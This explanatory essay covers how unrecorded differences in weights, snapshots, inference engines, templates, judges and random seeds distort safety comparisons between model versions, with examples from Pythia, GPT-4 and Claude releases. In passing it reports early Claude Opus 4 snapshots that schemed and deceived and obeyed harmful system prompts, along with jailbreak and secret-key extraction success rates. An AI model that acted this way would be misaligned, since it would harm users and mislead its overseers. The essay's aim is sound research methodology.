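# Hidden differences between model versions in AI safety comparisons

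## What must be equal when two versions of a model are compared

Much of the evidence in AI safety comes from comparing two versions of one language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a typical study, researchers take a model that declines most harmful requests, train it a little further on new examples, and give both versions the same harmful requests. The new version declines fewer of them, and the researchers attribute the change to the extra training. That reasoning is sound if the extra training is the only difference between the versions, but often it isn't. The versions may also differ in the software that ran them, the exact text they received, or which file the researchers downloaded. The researchers then attribute the effect of an unrecorded difference to the training.

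In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) compared two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with retrained copies of each. They trained the copies on 14,624 everyday question-and-answer pairs, with no safety-related questions, and then tested the models on the 440 unsafe instructions in SORRY-Bench, a public test set. In every case, the retrained copies followed substantially more of these instructions than the originals did. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety in two other models after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But Fraser and colleagues also found that seemingly trivial details of the procedure changed their scores, and they asked how anyone can meaningfully compare the safety of two models.

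### One request, from typed text to score

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can copy them exactly. A *checkpoint* is the weights as saved at one moment of training. *Fine-tuning*, the extra training in the example above, starts from an existing checkpoint and produces new weights by training on a smaller set of data. An *ablation* removes or suppresses one component or internal direction of a model to see what changes, and a *patch* is a targeted change meant to fix or remove one behaviour or piece of knowledge. The change a study sets out to measure is its *intervention*, and the versions it compares, which share an origin, are *siblings*. One common measure is the *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

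When someone types a question about picking locks into a chat window, the service may first add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator. A *chat template* then wraps the conversation in fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking. Templates can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, describes two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, one that uses a pair of instruction markers around the user's message and another that uses a token naming each speaker's role. According to the guide, using the wrong markers drastically reduces performance. Next, the *tokenizer* cuts the wrapped text into numbered units called tokens, which are the model's only input.

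The tokens go to an *inference engine*, the software that runs a trained model. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the steps in one widely used engine. A scheduler picks which waiting requests to process together, as a batch. The engine passes their tokens through the weights and obtains a score for every token that could come next. It chooses either the top-scoring token (greedy decoding) or a random draw whose spread depends on a setting called temperature. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker, a forbidden string appears, or the answer reaches a length limit. Then it converts the tokens back into text, and the service may run a filter over the result. The *serving stack* is everything between the user's request and the weights: engine, hardware, numerical precision, default settings, system prompt and filters. Operators often reduce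 precision through *quantization*, which means storing weights or doing arithmetic with fewer bits to save memory and time.

A safety test adds the step of deciding whether the answer counts as a refusal. Another language model, called the judge, usually makes this decision.

Any of these steps can change the score even if the weights stay the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one checkpoint on 1,319 maths problems and changed only the length limit. With 8 tokens per answer it scored 0.08%, because the limit cut off every answer; with 1,024 it scored 93.18%. Rewording the judge's instructions can also change the score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model twelve differently worded sets of instructions, and the harmful-response rate for the model DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changing the measure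 can even reverse the apparent effect of fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), one judge rated a small Llama model less harmful after five passes through its training data than after one, while a second judge, which scored compliance with unsafe requests, rated it more compliant.

### Splitting a difference into weights and conditions

Write a measured score as M(w, c), where w stands for the weights and c for the running conditions: template, tokenizer, serving stack, length limit, judge and whatever else lies outside the weights. A study reports the score of a new version, M(w1, c1), minus the score of the old one, M(w0, c0). Adding and subtracting the same term, M(w1, c0), splits that difference in two:

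M(w1, c1) − M(w0, c0) = [M(w1, c0) − M(w0, c0)] + [M(w1, c1) − M(w1, c0)]

The first bracket compares the new weights with the old under the old conditions, so it measures the effect of changing the weights. The second keeps the new weights and changes only the conditions, so it does not measure that effect.

Suppose the original model refuses 92% of harmful requests on the laboratory's usual setup. A colleague tests the fine-tuned copy on a different engine with a different template, and it refuses 81%, an apparent fall of 11 points. On the usual setup, the fine-tuned copy refuses 90%. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for 2 of the 11 points (92 − 90), and the change of setup accounts for the other 9 (90 − 81).

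Testing the new weights under the old conditions isolates the effect of the change in weights. Outsiders usually can't run this test if they can reach the model only through a company's service. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the credit assignment problem. Users see the output of a whole system, with its hidden prompts and filters, and can't separate the language model's part. The paper also describes a versioning problem, in which the system behind a given name may change between one test and the next. They argue that a reliable comparison of two models requires solving both problems, and that downloadable weights do this.

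Even when every measurement is available, how much of the difference between two versions is due to their weights depends on the test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 shows this. The table gives the harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the answer did not facilitate the harm, for that model and its predecessor. Anthropic tested both models through its programming interface (API) without a system prompt and on its consumer site, claude.ai, with one.

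| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Without a system prompt, the newer weights do worse by 2.27 points. On claude.ai the gap is 0.01 points, well within the margin of error. A reader who compared the old model's score without a system prompt to the new model's score on claude.ai would find an improvement of 2.59 points, although neither like-for-like comparison shows any improvement. (A wrong control animal reversed the result of a mouse study of the gene JNK2 in much the same way.) The claude.ai scores may not come from a single condition either, since Anthropic describes the system prompt it used for Fable 5.1 as that model's own. When weights and conditions interact, the effect of the new weights can be stated only for specific conditions, and detecting the interaction requires a crossed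 design with all four cells filled.

### Equal conditions are not enough

The first bracket isolates the weights but not the intervention, because w1 and w0 may differ by more than the change under study.

Verma compared the speed of two models with different internal designs, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The first test ran each model on a different engine version, so any difference in speed could have come from the software rather than the design. Verma then repeated the test with both models on the same engine version. Qwen3-8B, the older model, processed between 2.65 and 5.16 times as many tokens per second, depending on the length of the input. This still did not show the effect of design, because the models also differ in training, size and tokenizer.

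What closes the gap is a *matched control*, a sibling that shares everything with the treated version except the intervention. Call its weights wm. The first bracket then splits again:

M(w1, c0) − M(w0, c0) = [M(w1, c0) − M(wm, c0)] + [M(wm, c0) − M(w0, c0)]

Only the first of these new terms is part of the intervention's effect. If the matched control in the invented example refused 91%, fine-tuning on those particular examples would explain one point of the original eleven, and simply putting the model through a training run would explain another.

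Fraser and colleagues ran something close to such a control. Their procedure compressed the model to 4 bits and trained a small set of added weights, and either step might have reduced safety regardless of the data. So they had Llama-3.2-1B answer the training questions itself and fine-tuned it on its own answers, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. These copies fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than copies trained on the original answers. On one of the two datasets, they were slightly safer than the starting model after one pass through the data. This is good evidence that most of the harm came from the content of the original answers rather than from the fine-tuning procedure. Comparing the model only before and after the original fine-tuning could not have shown this.

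### Three kinds of hidden difference

A *hidden difference* is any difference between the model versions being compared, other than the intervention, that nobody recorded or noticed. It can enter when someone picks the weights by name, makes them, or runs them.

A model's name may not identify its weights, because a developer may keep several *snapshots*, dated or internal versions, under one product name. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 53 of them, or 73.6%, gave too little detail to identify the model precisely. None of the 53 discussed the problem. To test whether differences between snapshots mattered, they gave models a secret key and attacked them with prompts designed to extract it. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.63% of attempts and another in 16.11%. Two names can also refer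 to the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores cannot come from the weights.

Even when the correct files are compared, the two versions may differ in how they were made. The team may have fine-tuned from an earlier checkpoint than the one it later used as the baseline, or cleaned the data again between two training runs. The label is then correct, but the weights reflect a second change along with the intended one. A matched control removes this second difference only if its makers know about it.

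The last possibility is that **someone ran the siblings differently**. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, held weights, prompts, precision and hardware fixed and compared five inference engines with a reference program. One model's score on school maths problems varied by 16.6 percentage points. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, varied by 8.9 points, which is easily large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a fine-tune. Other differences of this kind have tiny effects. A change in how the engine batches requests can flip a refusal, but *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) puts the rate at roughly 0.16%, and the effect depends on the model and the serving stack.

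### Why repetition does not help

Language models' responses also vary at random. Repeating a test reduces this noise but doesn't fix every problem with a comparison. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave models the same harmful prompts repeatedly and found that a single try misclassifies 7.6% of them. It recommends at least three tries per prompt. Training adds randomness too. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. After four passes through the data, one copy fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another 82%.

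Averaging over independent runs reduces the uncertainty from this sort of scatter. The uncertainty of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so nine runs cut it to a third. Each run has to repeat the step that introduces the randomness. Testing one fine-tuned copy a hundred times doesn't show how a copy fine-tuned with another seed would have turned out.

A hidden difference biases every repetition in the same direction, so the average settles on the wrong number. A hundred reruns of the invented example, for instance, would give a very precise 11. Pape and colleagues ran every configuration with twelve seeds. The model with the 16.6-point gap, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored 78.47% on the reference program and 61.87% on the engine Ollama. The spread across seeds was zero to two decimal places on both, because greedy decoding leaves little to chance. A reader who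 saw those two scores with their error bars, and was told that one belonged to a fine-tuned copy, would have no reason to doubt it.

### The claims that depend on this

The most familiar case is the claim that a fine-tune caused harm. The claim that a patch worked has the same form, but the hoped-for change is in the opposite direction, with an attack that succeeded before the repair failing after it. This claim is harder to interpret because a developer may repair the weights or the filters around them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reproducing reported jailbreaks, mitigating them and testing again, on a system that combines safety training with several layers of classifiers. If the fix is in a classifier, the intervention is a change to c and the second bracket of the decomposition is the relevant one, because the weights may be as vulnerable to the attack as before.

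Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, relies on ablations. For example, a researcher suppresses an internal feature, sees that the model stops refusing requests, and infers that the feature causes refusal. The inference fails if the suppression also damaged something else, or if the altered copy ran on different software from the intact one.

Developers also claim at every launch that the new release is at least as safe as the last. OpenAI, for instance, describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns against checking such claims by comparing the scores in a new document with those in an old one. Its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and the card's scores for older models come from recent snapshots, which may not match the versions OpenAI tested at launch. Both w0 and c may therefore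 differ between the two documents.

In one of its tests, OpenAI kept the conditions the same for both models. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply, and compared its rate of disallowed replies with GPT-5.5's rate in the same simulation rather than in real use. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%, and no other category changed significantly. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5 in simulation with GPT-5.5 in real use, which isolates the effect of the conditions. The two rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. Much of that difference may be noise, but a difference of that size would have made the 40% rise in sexual content harder to interpret if OpenAI had compared GPT-5.6 Sol in simulation with GPT-5.5 in real use.

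## Establish which weights were tested

To measure the effect of a change in weights, a researcher has to know which weights produced each score. Most papers identify a model by its name, which is unreliable because the name's owner can assign it different weights at any time. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reportedly had the wrong weights under the names of two small research models for more than two years, and several published comparisons relied on them.

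### What each identifier fixes

| Identifier | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repository name | An owner and a label | Which files the owner keeps there today |
| Branch, such as "main" | A label for one version inside the repository | Which version that is, since the owner can move the label |
| Commit | Every file in the repository at one moment | Which of the files the software loads, and whether their description is true |
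| API alias, such as "gpt-4o" | A product line | Which snapshot answers |
| Dated snapshot | The version the developer says it is serving | Everything around the weights, and how long the version stays available |
| File hash | The exact contents of one file | Where the file came from, and whether a file with another hash holds the same weights |

Hugging Face keeps each model in a folder called a repository, and the version-control system Git records the folder's history. A commit is one recorded state of that folder. Git computes a commit's identifier from the folder's contents and history, so an owner can't change a file and keep the same identifier. A branch is a pointer to a commit, and the owner can move it to a different one. The two are easy to confuse because the "revision" setting in the loading code accepts either a commit identifier or a branch name. For example, the sample code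 on the card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* sets the revision to "step50000", which is a branch, though it looks like a permanent address for one checkpoint. If the code sets no revision, it loads whatever commit "main" points to that day.

Recording a model's commit pins the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights if they are stored together, as they are in an old file list for EleutherAI's *pythia-14m*. The list also has two copies of the weights, one in PyTorch's own format and one that a conversion bot later added in a newer format called safetensors. It normally makes no difference which copy the software reads, but it apparently matters for one larger model in the same family.

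Models behind a company's service have no public commit. The company offers an alias, which it can redirect to a newer version, and often a dated snapshot. Michaelov and colleagues counted three dated versions of GPT-4o and warned that the default might change with each release. They also cite a test of recognising prime numbers, on which performance shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 half of that comparison, because OpenAI has retired both versions. Michaelov and colleagues write that findings about a model expire when it is retired.

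Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that lets users choose an exact version, commits to keeping old versions available and gives assurances on both points. They advise anyone who has to use a closed model to report the approximate version and the date of the test. These details mainly help readers see when they should definitely not assume the same behaviour. Downloadable weights can also change or disappear, so they recommend recording where and when the weights were downloaded and, if resources allow, storing a copy.

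### Why equal weights can have different hashes

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If two files have the same hash, they are for all practical purposes identical, including their weights, though files with different hashes may also contain identical weights.

EleutherAI states that the "step143000" branch of its Pythia models corresponds exactly to "main". Pythia Paths, an anonymous note on the models, reports that the two branches point to different commits for the 70-million-parameter model trained on deduplicated data. The PyTorch weight files on the two branches have the same hash, but the safetensors files do not. The note suggests that a later conversion could explain this, though nothing in the repository confirms it.

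Conversion can change a file's hash without changing its weights because a safetensors file begins with a header, which lists each block of numbers by name, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The hash changes if a tool adds a line to the header, writes the blocks in another order or splits a large file into several. Loading two such files and comparing them number by number shows whether their weights match. A laboratory that expects to convert its files can also compute a second hash from the numbers alone, taken in a fixed order. Conversion to a lower precision, however, rounds the numbers, so the converted copy is a new set of weights and needs its own test.

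A hash posted beside a file gives little protection against someone who can replace both. To guard against this, the developer can hash every file, list the hashes and sign the list with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the list and that the files haven't changed since.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is labeled correctly. If EleutherAI had signed a model trained on deduplicated data and called it the standard version, the signature would still have been valid. Detecting that mistake requires a link between the weights and their training data. EleutherAI's project page, saved in a 2025 copy by the software index Ecosyste.ms, already supplies part of that link by giving the expected SHA-256 hash of the deduplicated training file. A signed record pairing each model with the hash of its training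 file would let outsiders check the developer's records for consistency, but they would still have to trust the developer that the training run used that file.

### Pythia: one name, two training sets

EleutherAI built Pythia for controlled comparisons. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of English text, and another on a version of the Pile with duplicate documents removed. Training used about 300 billion tokens per model. According to the project page, that is just under one pass through the standard data and about one and a half passes through the deduplicated data, so the two models of each size differ in both their training text and how often it was repeated.

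In November 2023 EleutherAI added two smaller models, with 14 and 31 million parameters, at the request of alignment researchers. It listed both as standard on the project page and promised deduplicated versions later.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) then included these small models in *PolyPythias*, a study of how chance affects training. They trained nine more copies at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, changing only the random seed. All 45 new runs used the standard Pile. Together with the original model, which the paper calls seed 0, there were ten models at each size. The project page described them as "ten otherwise identical variants".

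Pythia Paths reports that at two of the five sizes, 14M and 31M, the archived seed-0 evaluations used models trained on the deduplicated Pile instead of the standard models. According to the note, the repositories pythia-14m and pythia-31m held the deduplicated models until late February 2026. EleutherAI then moved them to new repositories with "deduped" in the name and put standard models under the old names. The note gives the commits that the evaluations used, and both now belong to the history of the deduplicated repositories.

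An anonymous note is weak evidence for a claim about published research, but EleutherAI's own pages are consistent with it. The card for *Pythia-14M-deduped* describes a model trained only on deduplicated data. In the official *PolyPythias* collection, the seed-0 models are the deduplicated versions at 14 and 31 million parameters and the standard versions at the three larger sizes. However, the card also states that the 14-million model has no separate standard version, which contradicts the note's account of what pythia-14m now holds. On balance, the mix-up very probably happened, but the note is the only source for its date and for which commits produced the published scores. The note gives full identifiers that anyone can look up.

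How much this matters depends on the measurement. For average accuracy, one model in ten at each affected size had the wrong training data, and van der Wal and colleagues report medians, which a single odd model barely moves. Their measure of agreement between seeds is more exposed. It compares the answers of each new model with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

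A kappa of 1 means two models always choose the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Because seed 0 is always the reference, each of the nine comparisons at each affected size compares a model trained on standard data with one trained on deduplicated data. Any disagreement caused by the difference in training data therefore looks like an effect of the seed.

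The paper's general conclusion probably still holds. van der Wal and colleagues found that kappa settled at about 0.5 by the end of training, and three of their five model sizes had no mix-up. But the same figure helps to explain how the problem could go unnoticed. On questions with four equally likely answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree 62.5% of the time. They already disagree on more than a third of the questions, so a little extra disagreement from the training data would not stand out. Leaving out seed 0 and comparing the nine new models with one another would give a clean estimate, based on 36 pairs per size.

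Other papers used the same model names. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) pools seed 0 with the nine other seeds, for ten models at each of the five sizes. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) lists the 14- and 31-million-parameter models as trained on the standard Pile and the larger ones as trained on the deduplicated version. If the note is right, every model in that paper was trained on deduplicated data. The comparison across sizes was then cleaner than the researchers believed, and a reader who attributed a difference between small and large models to the data would have been wrong.

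Even after the files were moved, two repositories called *pythia-14m* may hold models trained on different data. Another account, cosail-knu, still hosts a copy under a card headed "Pythia-14M-deduped".

The error was discovered because the evaluation software had recorded a commit along with the name. EleutherAI's older results contain less information. Pythia Paths checked the 27 result files for the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model and found that they name branches but give no commit or hash for the model tested.

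### Two more faults in the same suite

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, one person's account of trying to repeat the training of the standard 2.8-billion model, reports a problem with the published weights. The pythia-2.8b repository should contain the model trained on standard data at each stage of training, but its single-file weights are the same at every checkpoint and almost identical to the finished deduplicated model. The repository also has a set of weights split into several files, which exactly match the deduplicated model at each step.

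So a researcher studying how a behaviour develops during training would see no development with one set of files and the wrong model's development with the other. Someone comparing the final standard and deduplicated models would find almost no difference and might conclude that removing duplicates has no effect. Recording the commit would not have prevented these errors, because the repository contains both sets of files at once. The record has to include the name of the file the software loaded, and preferably its hash.

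EleutherAI found an earlier set of faults itself, and in April 2023 it released retrained versions of the whole suite under the existing names and moved the original models to names ending in "v0". In the original runs, the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters used batches of 4 million tokens, and the others used batches of 2 million. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, fell to zero by the end of training for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its starting value for the rest. Anyone who compared small and large models from these runs to study the effect of size was also comparing different batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. The retrained models all use the same batch size and the same form of schedule.

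EleutherAI found that the retraining had no effect on benchmark performance. This is reassuring for studies of benchmark scores, but less so for studies of the weights themselves or of rare behaviours, which benchmarks don't measure.

The change also means that some model names in older papers now refer to different weights. A paper from March 2023 that names pythia-1.4b describes weights that are now called pythia-1.4b-v0. The original 1.4-billion model at "step1000" had taken only 500 training steps, each on twice as many tokens, and EleutherAI relabelled it so that equal labels would mean equal amounts of text. Comparing that model with a retrained one at "step1000" therefore matches the amount of training text but not the number of updates to the weights. Papers from before January 2023 use still older names, because EleutherAI renamed the suite that month to count parameters differently.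 "1.3B" became "1.4B", and "350M" became "410M". At the same time, EleutherAI replaced one model that a typing error had made smaller than intended.

Pythia was probably not unusually careless. Outsiders could find these faults because EleutherAI published its data, checkpoints, settings and change log. Commercial developers publish much less, so the lack of similar reports about their models is poor evidence that those models have no similar errors.

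### How often papers leave the model unclear

Evertz and colleagues could not identify the model in 53 of 72 papers, and another nine had the same problem in part of the work, for a total of 62 (86%). They looked for a model identifier, snapshot, commit or quantization level, whichever applied. The papers came from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, so the share may differ in alignment research or newer work.

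To see what a missing version can hide, they rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech. The original study had named its model only as GPT-4. They ran the method on three versions that OpenAI still offered:

| Version | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 82.05% | 87.07% | 88.70% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41.03% | 95.52% | 77.16% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 61.54% | 88.07% | 82.45% |

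Recall is the share of hateful posts that the method caught, and precision is the share of flagged posts that were hateful. The method missed more than half of the hateful posts with the preview version and fewer than one in five with the oldest version. The outputs suggested that the newer versions apply a stricter definition of hate. For example, GPT-4.1 labelled one abusive post about an unvaccinated person as insulting but classed it as toxic rather than hateful. GPT-4.1 is arguably a separate model rather than a snapshot of GPT-4, but even without it, two versions that a paper could reasonably call "GPT-4" differ by 41 points in recall.

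Some snapshots barely differ. In the secret-key test, three versions of GPT-4 Turbo revealed the key in 1.81%, 2.13% and 2.31% of 1,000 attempts each, a spread that chance could easily produce. But nobody can tell in advance which snapshots will behave alike.

For downloadable models, the ambiguity often comes from quantized copies that other people make and share. Evertz and colleagues tested the same attacks on CodeLlama 7B from two distributors. Attacks on the unquantized versions succeeded at similar rates, 18.21% and 19.39%. At 4 bits, the rates were 15.49% for one distributor's copy and 58.16% for the other's. A paper that reports testing "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" could be referring to either copy. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the files from that of the software that ran them, so both may have contributed to the difference.

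Microsoft handled an update to its small model Phi-3 mini better. Like other developers, it released the new weights under the existing name, but it also published benchmark results for both versions and documented the commit. Readers of an older paper can therefore work out which version was probably used.

### Snapshots in developers' own tests

Developers know which weights they are testing, but their safety reports often combine results from several snapshots because testing starts before training ends. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot and advised against releasing that version because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic released a later snapshot and traced part of the bad behaviour in early ones to a training dataset it had accidentally left out. Apollo's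 finding is strong evidence about the snapshot it tested, but weak evidence either that the released model behaves as badly or that Anthropic fixed the problem. Showing a fix would require the same test on the final weights.

Anthropic also tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6. When a safety report covers several snapshots, two of its results can come from different weights, so a reader can't assume that one model had both properties. For example, one snapshot might refuse dangerous requests and another might behave honestly, with no snapshot doing both. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns of the same problem with the older models' scores.

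Developers sometimes carry test results over from one release to the next. Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update, rested partly on tests of Opus 4. This saves effort and may be reasonable for a small update, but it assumes that nothing relevant changed. Evertz and colleagues found a similar problem in research, where 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed (47.2%) extended findings from the models they tested to other models without enough evidence.

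The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, sets conditions for this kind of inference. It lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular systemic risk. The reference model must have been through the code's risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, and the developer must know enough about how it works. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on relevant lightweight capability benchmarks. It must have no known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk. A developer that meets these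 conditions does not need an independent outside evaluation for that risk.

The rule covers only known differences, so it misses a dataset left out by accident until someone finds the omission. The benchmarks offer some protection, but they measure capability, and a model can become more deceptive without becoming more capable. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the developer's records of what changed between the two models.

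In April 2025, Meta promoted its model Llama 4 Maverick with a second-place score from LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the weights that Meta released for download. The released version ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

In December 2024, OpenAI showed results for a preview of its o3 model, including 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at the lower of two computing budgets. The version it released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed to the test's organisers that the released model was not the one they had tested in December. The preview had also used far more computation per puzzle. Because both the weights and the running conditions changed, the fall of about 23 points can't be attributed to either change alone.

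### Inferring ancestry from the weights

When records are missing, the weights themselves hold some evidence of where they came from. The simplest check treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers, a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Identical weights score 1, and two unrelated lists of random numbers centred on zero score close to 0. The fault in Pythia 2.8B showed up because the supposed standard weights had a similarity above 0.99 to those of the deduplicated model. For comparison, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* gives a similarity of about 0.45 between the standard and deduplicated models in the original v0 release, which EleutherAI trained separately.

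A similarity score needs a baseline, which a more formal test provides. The order of the internal units in a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections to the neighbouring layers doesn't change how the model behaves. If two models began from independent random weights, the actual order of units in one should match the other no better than a shuffled order does. The tester therefore computes the similarity for the actual order and for, say, 99 random shuffles. If the models are independent, the actual order has a 1 in 100 chance of beating all 99.

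A positive result shows that the two models are not independent, but not that one descends from the other. The v0 Pythia pair had a similarity of 0.45, which is far too high for unrelated random weights, yet neither model came from the other. The similarity probably arose because both models started from the same random numbers, as EleutherAI trained the suite with a single default random seed. The test can't distinguish shared starting weights from later copying, or show which of two related models came first.

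A negative result also has limits. A developer can train a new model on the written answers of an old one and pass on much of its behaviour without copying any weights. Someone can also hide a copy by shuffling its units, and a simple comparison will miss it unless the tester first works out which units correspond. All of these tests need the weights, so they can't establish what a company's service is running.

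For safety comparisons, the most serious limit of ancestry tests is that they can miss important differences between closely related models. Fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses while barely changing its weights, so two models with a similarity of 0.99 may differ greatly in safety. Two neighbouring checkpoints from one training run will both pass as the parent of a fine-tuned copy. An ancestry test can catch a baseline from the wrong family, but a researcher still needs the hash of the file that the fine-tuning started from to confirm that the baseline is the exact checkpoint.

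## Match the training data and account for random seeds

A hash can show which weights a researcher tested, but not how the developer made them. Two sibling models with well-documented origins can still differ because the developer left a dataset out of one training run or used a different random seed, number of steps or order of examples. Unless the control matches the intervention model in these respects, the measured effect of the intervention will include the effects of these differences.

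### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 often did what the system prompt asked, even when it was extremely harmful. When Anthropic set them up as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identities and tried extensively to find weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic also tested system prompts for apps that deceive their own users, such as a medical adviser that sells sham products. The early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the released model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

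Anthropic found while investigating that it had left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. This omission is a persuasive explanation because the snapshots misbehaved in exactly the situation that the missing data covered. But Anthropic does not think it was the only cause. The problem largely went away only after Anthropic restored the dataset and made several other kinds of changes to its fine-tuning.

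The history of the repair can't show how much each cause contributed, because the released model differs from the early snapshots in the restored data, the other changes and the amount of training. The need for several changes also doesn't prove that the problem had several causes. A dataset may work less well when it is added late in training than when it is used as planned, and a change can fix a problem even if what it changed wasn't a cause.

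Four training runs would separate the causes. All would start from the checkpoint at which Anthropic should have used the dataset and run for the same number of steps. One would repeat the original training unchanged, one would add only the dataset, one would make only the other changes, and one would do both. If adding the dataset alone brought compliance down to the level of earlier Claude models, the omission would be enough to explain the problem. If compliance stayed high, something else must have contributed. Anthropic would have to repeat each run with several seeds because chance can also shift compliance rates.

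Unwanted data can also get into a model's training set by accident. Claude Opus 4's pretraining data, the general text used before fine-tuning, contained about 150,000 transcripts that Anthropic had published with an earlier paper. The paper's fictional setting involved a poultry company called Jones Foods that wanted the model to play down animal welfare. The transcripts entered the training data without the system prompts that explained the fiction, and an early snapshot of Opus 4 sometimes referred to instructions about Jones Foods that nobody had given it. Anthropic largely removed this behavior with another dataset, but concluded that it could no longer rely on the paper's tests for Opus 4 as it had for earlier models. A difference between Opus 4 and an earlier model on those tests might only reflect Opus 4's exposure to the transcripts.

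### How often a single fine-tune misleads

Training runs on identical data still produce slightly different models. To measure this variation, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned both of their models on each of two datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, or passes through the data, which gave 100 checkpoints. The control in which Llama was trained on its own answers added another 50.

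The overall loss of safety was so large that a single fine-tune would probably have been enough to detect it. The seed matters much more when a researcher compares two ways of fine-tuning, because the difference between them is smaller. The spread was widest among the five Llama copies fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, whose rates of fulfilling unsafe requests differed by up to 9 points. If such rates follow a normal distribution, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. This includes random variation in the answers, which alone would produce a standard deviation of at most about 2 points. The difference between two single copies then has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.9, or about 5.5 points.

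Suppose that a new method really does lower the rate, and a researcher fine-tunes equal numbers of copies with and without it. This is the chance that the comparison will favour the wrong method:

| True difference | One copy each | Three copies each | Five copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 36% | 26% | 21% |
| 4 points | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 8 points | 7% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

Most comparisons should be more reliable than this, because the calculation uses the widest spread that Fraser and colleagues found. Still, in their temperature test, the Llama copies were on average more harmful at 0.7 than at 0, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one copy could have concluded otherwise. Mistral showed no clear effect. Raising the temperature also adds noise. In *The Instability of Safety*, a single try agreed with the verdict from repeated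 tries 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.

How much results vary between random seeds depends on the measure. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds of matched fine-tuning recipes for Qwen3-8B. The rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate at which the model refused harmless requests differed by as much as 8 points.

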